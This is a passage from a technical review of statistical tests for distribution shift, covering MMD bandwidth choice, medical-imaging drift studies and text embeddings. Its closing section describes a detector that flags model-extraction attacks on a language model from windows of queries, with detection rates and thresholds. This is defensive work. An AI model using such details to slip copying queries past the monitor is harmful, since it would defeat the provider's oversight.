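Here p and q are the densities of P and Q, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t × ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. The general method estimates the density ratio with kernels on one part of the data and calculates the divergence on the rest. The estimate is *regularised*, meaning a penalty keeps the ratio from becoming too extreme where there are few inputs.

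One of their experiments imitated a search for new particles. The reference readings followed a smoothly falling curve, and the altered sample followed the same curve with a narrow bump added at 4, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest bump contained only about 5% of the readings, but made readings at its centre roughly 100 times as common. The density ratio is therefore large there, while the squared MMD can be at most 2 × 0.05², or 0.005.

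With 1,000 readings in each sample, a regularised version of the chi-squared test called DrMMD had more power than the ordinary MMD, which did poorly on small bumps. DrMMD is equivalent to an MMD with a modified kernel, so the plain Gaussian kernel partly explains the ordinary MMD's poor performance. But when the change was smooth ripples added to a uniform distribution, the ordinary MMD did best.

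A team that cannot predict the type of change can combine these statistics. Ribero and colleagues used the MMD-FUSE approach to combine bandwidths and penalties for each divergence, then the MMDAgg approach to combine the divergences. The resulting test, f-Agg, ranked second to the MMD on the smooth ripples and lost little power by including the other statistics.

### Matching the bandwidth to the change

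In August 2026, Kaleche proposed a more specific rule, setting the bandwidth to the size of the change. The experiments used windows of 200 embeddings of news articles and online discussions, with each embedding compressed by PCA to about nine numbers. One simulated attack made the embeddings less varied, then restored their original mean and covariance exactly.

A Gaussian (RBF) kernel with the median rule barely distinguished attacked windows from normal ones, with an AUC of 0.60. Reducing the bandwidth to a quarter of the median distance or less raised the AUC to 1.00. Kurtosis, which uses fourth powers to measure how heavy a distribution's tails are, also reached 1.00 and took about a twenty-fifth of the time. A team that also monitored kurtosis would not have needed a kernel test for this attack. But a kernel test detected Kaleche's other attack, described earlier, when kurtosis and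 other statistics failed.

Kaleche also derived a limit on tests that use moments, the averages of powers and products of the features. If the data are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, then detecting a feature of size ε that contains a share f of the inputs requires moments of order at least:

ln(1/f) / (2ε)

For 5% of the inputs and a size of 0.1, the formula gives order 15. The mean and covariance are moments of order 1 and 2, so monitoring only those could easily miss the change. The formula gives only a minimum, so moments of order 15 may not be enough. It does not apply to the MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which is not limited to a fixed order of moments.

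To find the best bandwidth, Kaleche replaced a small share of the embeddings with a compact group of known radius and tried 24 bandwidths. Across 26 measurements, the best bandwidth was typically 1.12 times the radius, and half of the values were between 1.01 and 1.52 times the radius. Some were about four times the radius, and in those cases detection had two peaks of similar height, one near the size of the change and the other near the median distance. The median rule can therefore work well even for a small change, but it is unreliable.

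The size of the change is rarely known in advance. Kaleche estimated it by finding the distance at which altered windows had the largest excess of close neighbours over normal ones. The estimate was 1.6 to 3 times too large, but halving it gave an AUC of at least 0.95 in both cases tried. The method uses the windows' labels, so a team would need to estimate the size on separate data or repeat the calculation after every shuffle.

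Trying a range of bandwidths with MMD-FUSE or MMDAgg avoids this problem, but the spacing matters. Biggs and colleagues used ten evenly spaced bandwidths. In the four-cluster example, their rule gives about 0.5, 13, 26 and so on up to 115, and only the first is close to the scale of the change. Multiplying each bandwidth by 1.8 to get the next (0.5, 0.9, 1.7, 3.1 and so on) would cover the same range with the same number of kernels, and would cover small changes much better.

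## Trials on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, 2023 and 2024

In most of the benchmark shifts so far, researchers altered the images themselves, for example by adding noise or rotating them. Trials on medical images have concentrated on **subgroup shift**, in which the mix of patients changes but no single image is unusual. An example is the hospital described earlier, which validated a model on all ages and then used it mainly on the elderly. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires makers of medical devices to collect and analyse data on a device's performance and safety throughout its lifetime, so they have to watch for subgroup shift.

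### 130,486 retinal photographs

In a 2024 study, Koch and colleagues used 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients in California. They first trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image-recognition network, to grade diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. The network graded 87% of the test images correctly on a five-grade scale.

The model's sensitivity, the share of images with referable disease that it flagged, differed widely between groups. It was 0.66 overall, 0.79 for Indian patients and 0.50 for Native American patients. The last figure is uncertain because it comes from only 261 images, of which about 37 would show referable disease at the dataset's average rate. For patients with another illness, such as cataract or glaucoma, sensitivity was higher than for other patients (0.82 against 0.58), but accuracy over the five grades was lower (0.84 against 0.87).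 A larger share of these patients would therefore raise overall sensitivity but lower overall accuracy.

To simulate a subgroup shift, the team kept the full mix of patients in the reference sample and filled the deployment sample from one group alone. These are extreme changes, but some are much larger than others:

| Deployment sample contains only | Group's share of the reference data | Best possible accuracy of a domain classifier |
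|---|---|---|
| Latin American patients | 69% | 65% |
| Women | 60% | 70% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 40% | 80% |
| White patients | 11% | 94% |
| Patients with another illness | 10% | 95% |
| Patients of African descent | 8% | 96% |
| Asian patients | 6% | 97% |

The last column follows from the earlier formula for the best accuracy, ½ + ½ × TV, where TV is the total variation distance. If a group makes up a share s of the reference sample and all of the deployment sample, TV is at most 1 − s, so the accuracy is at most 1 − s/2. A classifier reaches this limit only if the images reveal the group perfectly.

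Koch and colleagues compared three tests at the 5% significance level. The first was a classifier test comparing mean logits from a ResNet-50, and the second was a deep-kernel test. The third applied a KS test to each of the grading model's five outputs, with a Bonferroni correction. Each test compared up to 500 images from each distribution. The classifier and deep-kernel tests also required separate training images from both distributions.

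The classifier test did best overall. With 500 training images from each distribution, it always detected the shifts in image quality and in the presence of a second eye disease. The other two tests matched it on the disease shift, probably because a second disease affects the grades that the model assigns. Both did worse on image quality, especially the deep kernel test.

A change in patient sex was much harder to detect, and human experts cannot see a patient's sex in a retinal photograph. The classifier test detected the all-female sample 79% of the time, but only after training on 30,000 images from each distribution. The other tests failed to detect the change.

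Image tests are meant to detect changes in properties that nobody records. A clinic that recorded its patients' sex would hardly need one to detect a change in the proportion of women. If 60% of its patients are normally female, the chance that six in a row are women is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, so six consecutive records of women would be enough for an alarm at the 5% level.

Such properties can matter more than the recorded ones. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. Its accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded properties, such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray, and from 0.61 to about 0.9 across 15 groups found by a clustering algorithm. Part of this wider range results from the algorithm's use of the classifier's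 own predictions to form the groups, and the worst group consisted of images that the classifier almost always labelled as enlarged hearts. But pacemakers were a defining feature of another group with low accuracy, and only 200 of the 22,281 test images had any annotation for pacemakers.

The tests detected shifts in ethnicity most easily when the shift was towards a rare group. The classifier and the deep kernel needed 100 training images to detect an all-White sample every time, and 500 for a sample of only Asian patients or only patients of African descent. The classifier needed 2,000 to detect an all-Latin American sample almost every time, and the other two tests could not detect it. Koch and colleagues suggest that a shift towards a rare group resembles the arrival of entirely new images. The percentages in the table fit this explanation, since replacing 94% of the patients is a much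 bigger change than replacing 31%.

All three tests also easily detected truly new images, a set of 7,767 photographs too poor in quality for a doctor to interpret. The classifier and the deep kernel needed training, which used 100 images from each distribution. About 50 test images were enough for the classifier and the KS tests, and 200 for the deep kernel.

A partial change is more likely in a real clinic, so Koch and colleagues also made the low-quality images 5, 10 or 100 times as likely to enter the deployment sample. The classifier test was the best at detecting the weaker shifts, though even these were large. If the low-quality images were the 40% rated adequate, a factor of 5 would raise their share to 77%.

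### Resolution, network size and training data

The deep kernel worked on images of 96 × 96 pixels, because comparing every pair at the full 512 × 512 took too much memory. To check whether this explained its poor results, the team also ran the classifier test on the smaller images. The table gives detection rates with 1,000 training images:

| Shift | Test images | Classifier, 512 pixels | Classifier, 96 pixels | Deep kernel, 96 pixels |
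|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 100 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Image quality | 500 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Other illness | 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Other illness | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ethnicity | 100 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Ethnicity | 500 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Sex | 100 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Sex | 500 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Resolution explains some of the gap on image quality, but the classifier still did much better at 96 pixels. The deep kernel's 1.00 for ethnicity is puzzling because, if that row averages over the ethnic groups, it contradicts the finding that the deep kernel could not detect the all-Latin American sample.

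The size of the network mattered more than the resolution. On the quality shift, again with 1,000 training images and 500 test images, the detection rate was 1.00 with the ResNet-50 classifier, 0.99 with the smaller ResNet-18, and 0.18 with a shallow network of four convolutional layers.

The shallow network failed partly because it had too little training data. In a 2023 preprint on the same retinal collection, Koch and colleagues trained on all the available images, about 78,000 from the full mix. The shallow network then detected the quality shift every time with 500 test images. The ResNet-50 also detected the all-female sample every time, but only 66% of the time when it used the smaller images, so men's and women's retinas apparently differ in fine detail in these photographs.

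The preprint also shows how each test performed with less training data. With 100 test images, the classifier test's detection rate for the quality shift was 1.00 after training on all the data, 0.95 with a tenth of it and 0.72 with a hundredth. The deep kernel's rates were 0.22, 0.24 and 0.14. Increasing the data from a tenth to the full set did not help the deep kernel, so the difficulty was probably in training it.

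### Tissue slides from five hospitals

The 2023 preprint also reports tests on small image patches from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue. Five hospitals had prepared the slides, and their staining methods gave the images visibly different colours. A network trained on the mixture to detect tumours was right on 93% of patches from the hospital where it did best and 76% from the one where it did worst, so its accuracy would depend heavily on where a customer used it.

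Koch and colleagues simulated a change from the mixture of hospitals to each of the five hospitals alone. The classifier test detected all five changes very reliably, and the deep kernel test did well with samples of about 50 patches or more. The KS tests on the tumour detector's outputs had much less power, and their results varied between hospitals.

Fifty patches are much easier to collect than 50 retinal photographs, because one slide yields thousands of patches. But patches from one slide share the same staining and patient, so 50 of them contain much less information about a hospital than 50 patches from different slides. A monitoring team should count slides or patients rather than patches when it plans its sample size.

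### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied a real shift, whereas the retinal and tissue studies created all of theirs artificially. Its 239,235 chest X-rays came from Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system near Toronto, and covered January 2016 to December 2020. The shift came with COVID-19, which introduced an unusual pattern of lung damage in March 2020 and kept patients with other illnesses away from the hospitals.

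The team monitored a network that looks for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They represented each X-ray by the network's 14 outputs and 512 features from an autoencoder that others had trained on public X-ray collections. They then used an MMD permutation test to compare 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier period, leaving a 30-day gap between the two, and repeated this as both periods moved forward through the data. When the hospitals took too few X-rays, the team lengthened the periods until each contained 500.

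The test signalled the arrival of COVID-19 and later the end of the first wave, both with a delay. Some delay is unavoidable with this design because a 30-day sample that ends a week into an outbreak consists mostly of images from before it, and a longer sampling period dilutes the change further. The test also could not distinguish the new disease from the absence of the usual patients, since both happened at once.

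The network's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed stable throughout. The correct answers came from a program that extracts those 14 findings from radiologists' reports, and COVID-19 is not one of them. The stable AUROC therefore shows that the network ranked the 14 findings about as well as before, but not whether it gave useful results for patients with COVID-19.

In the simulated shifts, too, averages over all findings hid most of the changes. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the overall scores changed by less than 3%. Scores for individual findings changed more, but tracking 14 of them takes a lot of work and the results are noisy.

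Kore and colleagues describe another way measured performance can stay the same while true performance falls. Suppose a hospital checks the model's answers for 90 men and 10 women each month, matching its usual mix of patients, and the model is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women. The measured error rate is 11%. If the mix reverses but the hospital keeps checking 90 men and 10 women, the measured rate is still 11%, while the true rate is 19%. A test on the inputs could alert the hospital to update its sampling.

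### Changing the mix a little at a time

Kore and colleagues simulated shifts by replacing between 5% and 50% of an ordinary sample with images from one group of patients. With 4,000 images in each sample, replacing 5% was enough to trigger an alarm when the new images came from patients aged 18 to 35, but 30% was needed for patients aged 65 or over.

Part of the reason is that only 6% of the usual patients were in the younger group, while 62% were in the older one. The mean embedding of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts, so:

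MMD(P, Q) = x × (1 − s) × MMD(group, all other patients)

Here x is the share of the sample replaced and s is the group's usual share. The factor 1 − s is 0.94 for the younger group and 0.38 for the older one, so the same replacement has about 2.5 times as much effect for the younger group. The rest of the difference is presumably because young patients' X-rays look more distinctive. However, the test was better at detecting extra inpatients, who made up 57% of the usual patients, than extra outpatients, who made up 19%, so extra patients from a rarer group are not always easier to detect.

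A change in the sex mix was hard to detect here as well. With 4,000 images per sample, the p-value fell below 0.05 when men replaced 40% of the sample. If half of the usual patients were men, this would have raised their share to 70%. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when men replaced 50% of the sample.

These two results are consistent. The threshold for the squared MMD is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of images in each sample, so the smallest detectable x is proportional to 1/√n. If the smallest detectable x is 40% with 4,000 images, it would be 113% with 500. Since x cannot exceed 100%, by this rough calculation the test could not reliably detect even an all-male sample of 500. The test would need about 64,000 images in each sample to detect a replacement of 10%.

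Testing the network's outputs alone was nearly as sensitive as testing them together with the autoencoder features. A hospital that already stores a model's outputs would therefore lose little by testing only those, at least for the kinds of change in this study.

### How long a clinic needs to collect the images

The two main studies differ in the size of the changes and in the data available to each test:

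| | Retinal photographs (2024) | Chest X-rays (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated subgroup shift | one group replaces the whole mix | one group replaces 5% to 50% of the sample |
| Real shift | none | COVID-19 |
| Recent images used for training | up to 30,000 for the classifier and deep kernel, none for the KS tests | none |
| Images in each test sample | 10 to 500 | 500 to 4,000 |

Kore and colleagues estimate that a large provider would collect 4,000 new chest X-rays in days and a small one in months. Their own dataset averages almost exactly 4,000 usable images a month, after the team discarded more than half of the originals.

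Retinal clinics can be far slower. Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues (2023), in *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, followed four US health centres that used an AI system to diagnose diabetic retinopathy. The authors work for the system's maker. A year after its introduction, the four centres together performed 174 examinations a month, up from 89 at the start. At that rate, the samples in the retinal study would take this long to collect, counting one image per examination:

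| Purpose | Recent images needed | Four centres together | One average centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier test for uninterpretable images | 150 | 4 weeks | 3 months |
| KS tests on 500 images | 500 | 3 months | 11 months |
| Classifier test for lower image quality | 1,000 | 6 months | 2 years |
| Classifier test for patient sex | 30,500 | 15 years | 58 years |

The retinal dataset has about four images per patient. Counting all of them instead of one per patient would make collection up to four times as fast, but images of the same patient are not independent. The simulations drew images at random from a large pool, so most came from different patients, whereas 500 consecutive images from a clinic might come from only 125 people. The test would then have less power than the published rates suggest.

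A manufacturer can combine images from many clinics, which helps if the images have changed at all of them. If they have changed at only one of k equally busy clinics, combining makes the MMD k times smaller, so the test needs about k² times as many images. The combined images arrive k times as fast, so detection takes about k times as long as it would with that clinic's images alone. A manufacturer should therefore test each large clinic's images separately as well as testing the combined images.

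The classifier and the deep kernel must also be trained on recent images, which can be hard to obtain even though they need no diagnoses. Koch and colleagues expect manufacturers to manage this, because EU rules make them responsible for monitoring and they already have the technical expertise. An outside auditor would find it harder. KS tests on the model's outputs need no such training, so they may be the only practical choice in a new or small clinic, despite their lower power.

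### Why the rankings differ from small benchmark images

In the retinal study, the domain classifier did better than both KS tests on output scores and deep kernels. Earlier results on small images were the opposite. KS tests on output scores came first in the 2019 comparison, with the domain classifier near the bottom, and deep kernels later beat classifiers on CIFAR-10.1.

Koch and colleagues suspect that the classifier did better than the deep kernel because engineers have more experience training image classifiers than deep kernels. The preprint's finding that extra data did not help the deep kernel supports this explanation.

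The choice of network can also change whether classifiers or deep kernels rank higher. With 1,000 training images and 500 test images, the shallow classifier detected the quality shift at a rate of 0.18, the deep kernel at 0.42 and the ResNet-50 classifier at 1.00. Testing only the shallow classifier against the deep kernel would have made deep kernels look better. Small networks are common in benchmarks because they are adequate for 28-pixel images of digits.

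The KS tests can detect a shift only if it affects the monitored model's outputs. Rotating a photograph or adding strong noise usually does. A subgroup shift involves only kinds of images the model has already learned to handle, so the outputs may hardly change. The Bonferroni correction lowers the tests' power a little further.

The studies also counted data differently. In the 2019 comparison, the domain classifier trained on half of the sample, and the test used only its predicted labels. In the retinal study, the classifier trained on images in addition to the 500 test images, and the test used its logits. These differences favour the classifier in the retinal study, but are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the preprint, a classifier trained on a hundredth of the training data, including only about 300 lower-quality images, still detected the quality shift at a rate of 0.72 with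 100 test images. KS tests on 100 images, using a grading model trained on the full dataset, reached about 0.24. For a fair comparison, the KS tests should have had all 400 recent images, since the classifier used about 300 for training and 100 for testing.

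## Embeddings from pretrained image and text models, 2021 to 2026

The classifier test did best in the retinal study, but it needed hundreds or thousands of recent photographs for training. A pretrained encoder is a neural network that someone else has already trained on a large collection. The monitoring team uses it only to convert each input into an embedding, so the team doesn't have to set aside recent inputs for training and can use all of them in the test. Because the encoder was not trained on either sample, the permutation test keeps its false-alarm guarantee.

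Kernel tests also benefit from the more informative distances between embeddings. If a photograph moves two pixels to the left, thousands of pixel values change but the embedding hardly does. The drawback is that nobody trained the encoder for this particular deployment, and it may discard the very property that changes. What it keeps depends largely on how its makers trained it:

- **Supervised encoders** learn to predict labels, such as the kinds of object in the ImageNet photographs. They can discard anything that does not help with the labels.
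- **Self-supervised encoders** learn without labels. One method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It trains the network to give the two copies similar embeddings and to give different images different ones. The network has to keep the details that distinguish one image from another, but it may learn to discount the alterations themselves.
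- **Image–text encoders** learn to match images with their captions, so they mostly keep what captions describe.

### Supervised and self-supervised encoders on medical images

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compared encoders on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They changed the mix of patients, scanners or clinics, or the share of patients with the disease, and repeated each comparison 200 times. For every encoder, they reduced the embeddings to 32 principal components and ran an MMD permutation test. They also ran KS tests on the diagnostic model's outputs.

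The KS tests were best at detecting a change in the disease rate, which directly affects the model's outputs. With 1,000 images, the embedding tests detected fewer than half of these changes. The embedding tests did better when the images changed. The KS tests detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the sex mix of chest X-rays. With 250 mammography exams of four images each, the KS tests detected 25% of the changes in scanner, while tests on embeddings from every trained encoder detected at least 80%.

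Self-supervised encoders did best on subtle changes. They detected changes in sex mix 85% of the time on average with 250 X-rays and 100% of the time with 1,000. In one collection, neither the diagnostic model's own embeddings nor those of a supervised ImageNet encoder revealed a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25%, even in large samples.

Kore and colleagues could not detect a change in the ratio of male to female patients using 500 chest X-rays per sample. A plausible reason is that they used a different encoder, although the hospitals and the size of the reference sample also differed.

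A self-supervised encoder trained only on ImageNet photographs sometimes did better on X-rays and mammograms than one trained on the same type of medical image. On retinal photographs, it did about as well as RetFound, a large encoder trained on retinal images. A hospital can therefore start with a free general encoder and train its own only if tests on simulated shifts show a need.

Since no single test detected every shift, Roschewitz and colleagues combined the KS tests and the embedding test with a Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 images, the combination detected nearly every shift over 80% of the time. A two-class model has two KS tests on its outputs and one embedding test, so each test gets a significance level of 1.7%. This is stricter than necessary, because the two KS tests always agree.

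### Distinguishing a new disease rate from new images

The right response depends on the cause of the alarm. If more patients have pneumonia, adjusting the model's output probabilities may be enough. If a new scanner has changed the images, the same adjustment can make the predictions worse. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore added a procedure for identifying the cause:

1. Run the combined test, and continue only if it raises an alarm.
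2. Use the model's outputs to estimate how common each class is among the recent images.
3. Resample the reference images to match. If pneumonia seems to have risen from 20% to 40%, draw a reference sample with 40% pneumonia.
4. Repeat the embedding test. If it no longer finds a difference, attribute the alarm to the disease rate.
5. If a difference remains, the images have changed. Repeat the KS tests on the outputs. If they found a difference before the resampling and find none now, conclude that the disease rate has changed too.

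With 500 images (250 exams for mammograms), the procedure correctly identified 85% of the changes in disease rate and 89% of the changes in scanner or clinic. When both causes were present, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images.

Step 4 treats the absence of an alarm as evidence that the images are unchanged, but with a small sample the test may have too little power to detect a change. The hospital would then mistake a change in scanner for a change in the disease rate. Step 2 can also fail, because a new scanner may raise the model's pneumonia scores even if no more patients have pneumonia. A hospital should check a few dozen diagnoses before it adjusts the model's outputs.

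### Two hospitals with new scanners

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, an image–text encoder trained on 1.6 million pathology images with captions. The encoder can detect tumours without further training. The user supplies one description of a tumour image and one of a normal image, and the model picks the description whose embedding is closer to the image's embedding.

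The data were patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Three hospitals used the same scanner and supplied the reference sample, and the other two each used a different scanner. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each of these two. They measured how far each batch was from the reference sample, as a multiple of the typical distance for batches drawn from the reference sample itself:

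| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in the model's AUC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in average confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Every measure of input shift flagged both hospitals, but the model became much less accurate at only one. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the embeddings normally vary in each direction, was twice as large at the hospital where the model did slightly better. The multiples are probably too high because the baseline leaves out the variation that new slides from the original three hospitals would add.

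A large shift can be harmless because the model's answer depends only on where the image's 512-number embedding lies along one direction, the difference between the two text embeddings. A new scanner can move the image embeddings a long way in the other 511 directions without changing any diagnosis.

Average confidence, measured by how far the predicted probabilities were from 0.5, rose and fell with accuracy. This evidence is promising but weak, because the 20 batches from a hospital share its scanner and staining, so the study effectively compares two cases. Tumours were also present in half of the patches in every batch, whereas in practice confidence could change just because tumours had become rarer.

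### Changes that the final layer ignores

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed changes that could not affect a model's answers. They used two networks that convert a chest X-ray into 1,024 features. A final layer then computes logits, which are weighted sums of these features, and the model turns each logit into the probability of a finding such as an enlarged heart.

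Some changes to the features cancel out in the weighted sums. If a logit equals 2a + b, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 2 leaves it the same. In general, the final layer computes the logits as Wh + c, where W is the weight matrix, h the features and c a set of constants, so adding a change δ to h has no effect on the logits if Wδ = 0. The networks have 18 outputs, but seven have weights of practically zero, so the logits depend on only 11 of the 1,024 directions in which the features can vary.

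Badea and colleagues took the direction in which the features normally vary most and removed the part that affects the outputs. They then shifted every image's features along the remaining direction, by three different amounts in each of two networks. An MMD test on 64 principal components of the features detected all six shifts, but the same kind of test on five of the logits detected none. No output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

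The logit result was certain in advance because the harmless changes did not affect the logits. The experiment showed that these changes produced MMD values within the range for realistic alterations to the X-rays, such as blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness.

The team applied ten types of alteration at three strengths. Each test compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones:

| Change | Networks | Test on components of the features | Test on logits |
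|---|---|---|---|
| Feature changes with no effect on outputs | original two | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Altered X-rays | original two | 97% | 52% |
| Feature changes with no effect on outputs | two others | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Altered X-rays | two others | 95% | 60% |

With unaltered images, the tests on the original networks raised one or two false alarms in 30 trials, so excess false alarms don't explain the 97%. A better explanation is that the features moved mostly in directions that don't affect the outputs. In a typical case, about 87% of the squared change in the features had no effect on the five logits.

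Testing the logits can be more sensitive than testing the features. In the two additional networks, the researchers also made six small feature changes designed to shift the logits. The logit test detected the four larger ones, while the feature test detected none of the six. In the original networks, the feature test missed all six changes confined to directions outside the 64 components it had kept.

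The researchers then tried to predict how much each alteration would harm the model. For the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, the change in the average probabilities was the best predictor. Its typical error was 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always guessing the average harm. Predictions from the features did no better than that guess. For the model's ranking of patients, the MMD on the features was the best predictor, and the change in average probabilities was worse than guessing. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before it chooses a warning signal.

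The study's protocol required an average AUC of at least 0.75, but the original networks reached only 0.733 and 0.714. The team kept both after seeing these scores and disclosed the decision. The algebra holds for a model of any accuracy, but the alarm rates and the predictions of harm might differ for better models. The two additional networks passed 0.75 and gave similar alarm rates. However, all the alterations were artificial, and all four networks used the same X-rays.

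### Small lesions missing from the embedding

An embedding test can also miss a change that matters a great deal to patients. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested five large pretrained encoders, some trained on medical images and others on ordinary photographs. These encoders divide an image into small patches, compute a vector for each patch, and combine these vectors into one embedding for the whole image.

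The researchers blurred one square in half of a set of X-rays and trained a simple linear classifier to pick out the altered images from their embeddings. For a square of 8 × 8 pixels in an image of 1,024 × 1,024, its AUC was between 0.500 and 0.503 for every encoder, no better than guessing. An ordinary network trained on the area around the square reached 0.98 on one of the collections, so the blur was detectable in the pixels. It was also detectable in the encoders' patch vectors, since a classifier that used only the patches containing the blur was almost perfect.

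The encoder loses information about a small lesion when it combines the patch embeddings. If the lesion changes one of an image's 1,000 patches, the average embedding moves only a thousandth as far as that patch's embedding does, and natural variation in the other 999 easily hides this shift.

Real lesions gave a similar result. With whole-image embeddings from the RAD-DINO encoder, a classifier detected larger lung nodules with an AUC of 0.85 and smaller ones with an AUC of 0.61. Using only the patches that contained the lesion raised the AUC to at least 0.90 for every encoder and type of lesion, but a monitoring team could not select those patches because it does not know where the lesions are.

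Muthyala and colleagues classified single images and did not run two-sample tests, which can detect much weaker differences by averaging over many images. If the classifier's scores follow normal distributions, an AUC can be converted into a shift in standard deviations, and from there into a sample size for 80% power:

| AUC for one image | Shift in standard deviations | Images needed per sample |
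|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 1.04 | 14 |
| 0.54 | 0.14 | 780 |
| 0.503 | 0.011 | 140,000 |

The first row matches the best result for blur over a larger square of 64 × 64 pixels, and the second is typical of the weaker encoders on the same task. A two-sample test could detect both, but most hospitals could not detect the tiny blur. These figures are also optimistic, because they apply only when every recent image has changed and the team already knows the best direction to test. If only 5% of patients had a new kind of small lesion, the shift would be 20 times smaller and the test would need 400 times as many images.

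### Aerial photographs in windows of 16 to 64

The embeddings in Almansour and Tonguz's aerial-photograph study were partly adapted to the task, because the networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to classify one of the collections.

One comparison covered the Cramér–von Mises test; the KS, MMD and least-squares density difference tests from Alibi Detect; and the KS test and the Jensen–Shannon, Wasserstein and Hellinger distances from NannyML. The Cramér–von Mises test was already reliable with 16 images. With ResNet18, detection generally improved as the windows grew from 16 to 32 and 64 images, and even the Hellinger distance did better with the larger windows.

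Some tests required larger windows partly because they had to correct for many features. ResNet18 produces 512 features per image. With a large reference sample and Alibi Detect's default Bonferroni correction, a KS test on 16 images raises an alarm only if some feature has a gap of at least about 0.56. With 64 images, a gap of about 0.28 is enough.

The study also shows that a window of images can provide clear evidence of a change even when no single image does. Six detectors that examined one photograph at a time had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77 on one of the new collections. By the same conversion as above, the average score of 16 such photographs would be about three to four standard errors from normal.

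Speed depended on the software as well as the method. Alibi Detect's KS test was faster than NannyML's, and its MMD and density-difference tests were faster still because they ran on a graphics processor. For a drone, the time needed to collect 16 photographs may matter more than the speed of the test, but the measurements did not include it.

### Documents and sentences as vectors

Text must be converted to vectors before any of these tests can run. The oldest common method is TF-IDF, which counts the words in a document and gives rare words more weight. It assigns no similarity to "my card was declined" and "the payment didn't go through" because they share no words. A **document embedding** or **sentence embedding** is a vector computed by a neural network so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. Doc2Vec learns one vector per document from the words that occur in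 it. BERT, which Google released in 2018, computes a vector for each word in its context, and these are then combined into one vector for the text.

Text embeddings discard information too. BERT reads at most 512 words or pieces of words at once, so a change on the tenth page of a contract does not affect the embedding unless the software splits the document into parts.

Feldhans and colleagues (2021), in *Drift Detection in Text Data with Document Embeddings*, compared tests on Amazon film reviews and tweets about the 2020 US election. The MMD and the least-squares density difference both did better than separate KS tests on each embedding dimension. In the 2019 image comparison, by contrast, KS tests on a classifier's output scores performed best. A classifier has few output scores, each with a clear meaning, whereas a change of topic can shift hundreds of embedding dimensions slightly.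 KS tests with a Bonferroni correction are poor at detecting that kind of change. The tests also worked better on embeddings with fewer dimensions, as the theory of high-dimensional tests suggests.

*Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) ranks BERT first, Doc2Vec second and TF-IDF last as representations. With BERT, the KS test and the MMD both gave p-values of 0.00 at a drift level of 0.1, the lowest nonzero level on a scale from 0 to 1. This change was too easy to detect to show which test is better, and a useful benchmark needs changes weak enough that some tests miss them.

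*Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) used about three years of real data to study a classifier that decided whether a sentence was about shopping. The researchers used MMD to compare each month's BERT embeddings with those of the development data, and they report that the classifier did worse in months with a larger MMD. However, three years provide only about 36 data points, and the MMD and the classifier's performance may each simply have changed over time. The correlation would be more convincing if the MMD also predicted which months were unusually bad relative to the trend over time.

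In *Towards Reliable Drift Detection and Explanation in Text Data*, Feldhans and Hammer (2025) still contrast text with ordinary numerical data, for which many detection methods exist.

### Windows of queries to a language model

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) uses the MMD to detect customers of an online language model who are trying to copy it by collecting large numbers of its answers. Each of their queries can look ordinary, but thousands of them together may have an unusual mix of topics.

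The detector converts every query into a sentence embedding and compares a window of 1,500 queries with batches of past queries. It averages Gaussian kernels of four widths. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of the results from comparing 1,000 pairs of ordinary batches.

Across 14 combinations of ordinary and copying queries, the detector flagged 59% of windows in which 5% of the queries came from the copier, 94% of windows with 10%, and all windows with 25% or more. It flagged only 0.3% of ordinary windows, far below the expected 5%. This is probably because the detector averages each window's MMD over 20 reference batches, which makes the result vary less, while the threshold comes from single comparisons. Setting the threshold with the same averaging should bring the false-alarm rate closer to 5% and help the detector catch more windows with few copying queries.

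In a smaller trial with five of the combinations, increasing the window from 100 to 1,500 queries raised the detection rate for a 5% share from 1% to 74%. The square-root rule used for the chest X-rays also applies here, so a window 15 times as large can reveal a share about 3.9 times smaller.

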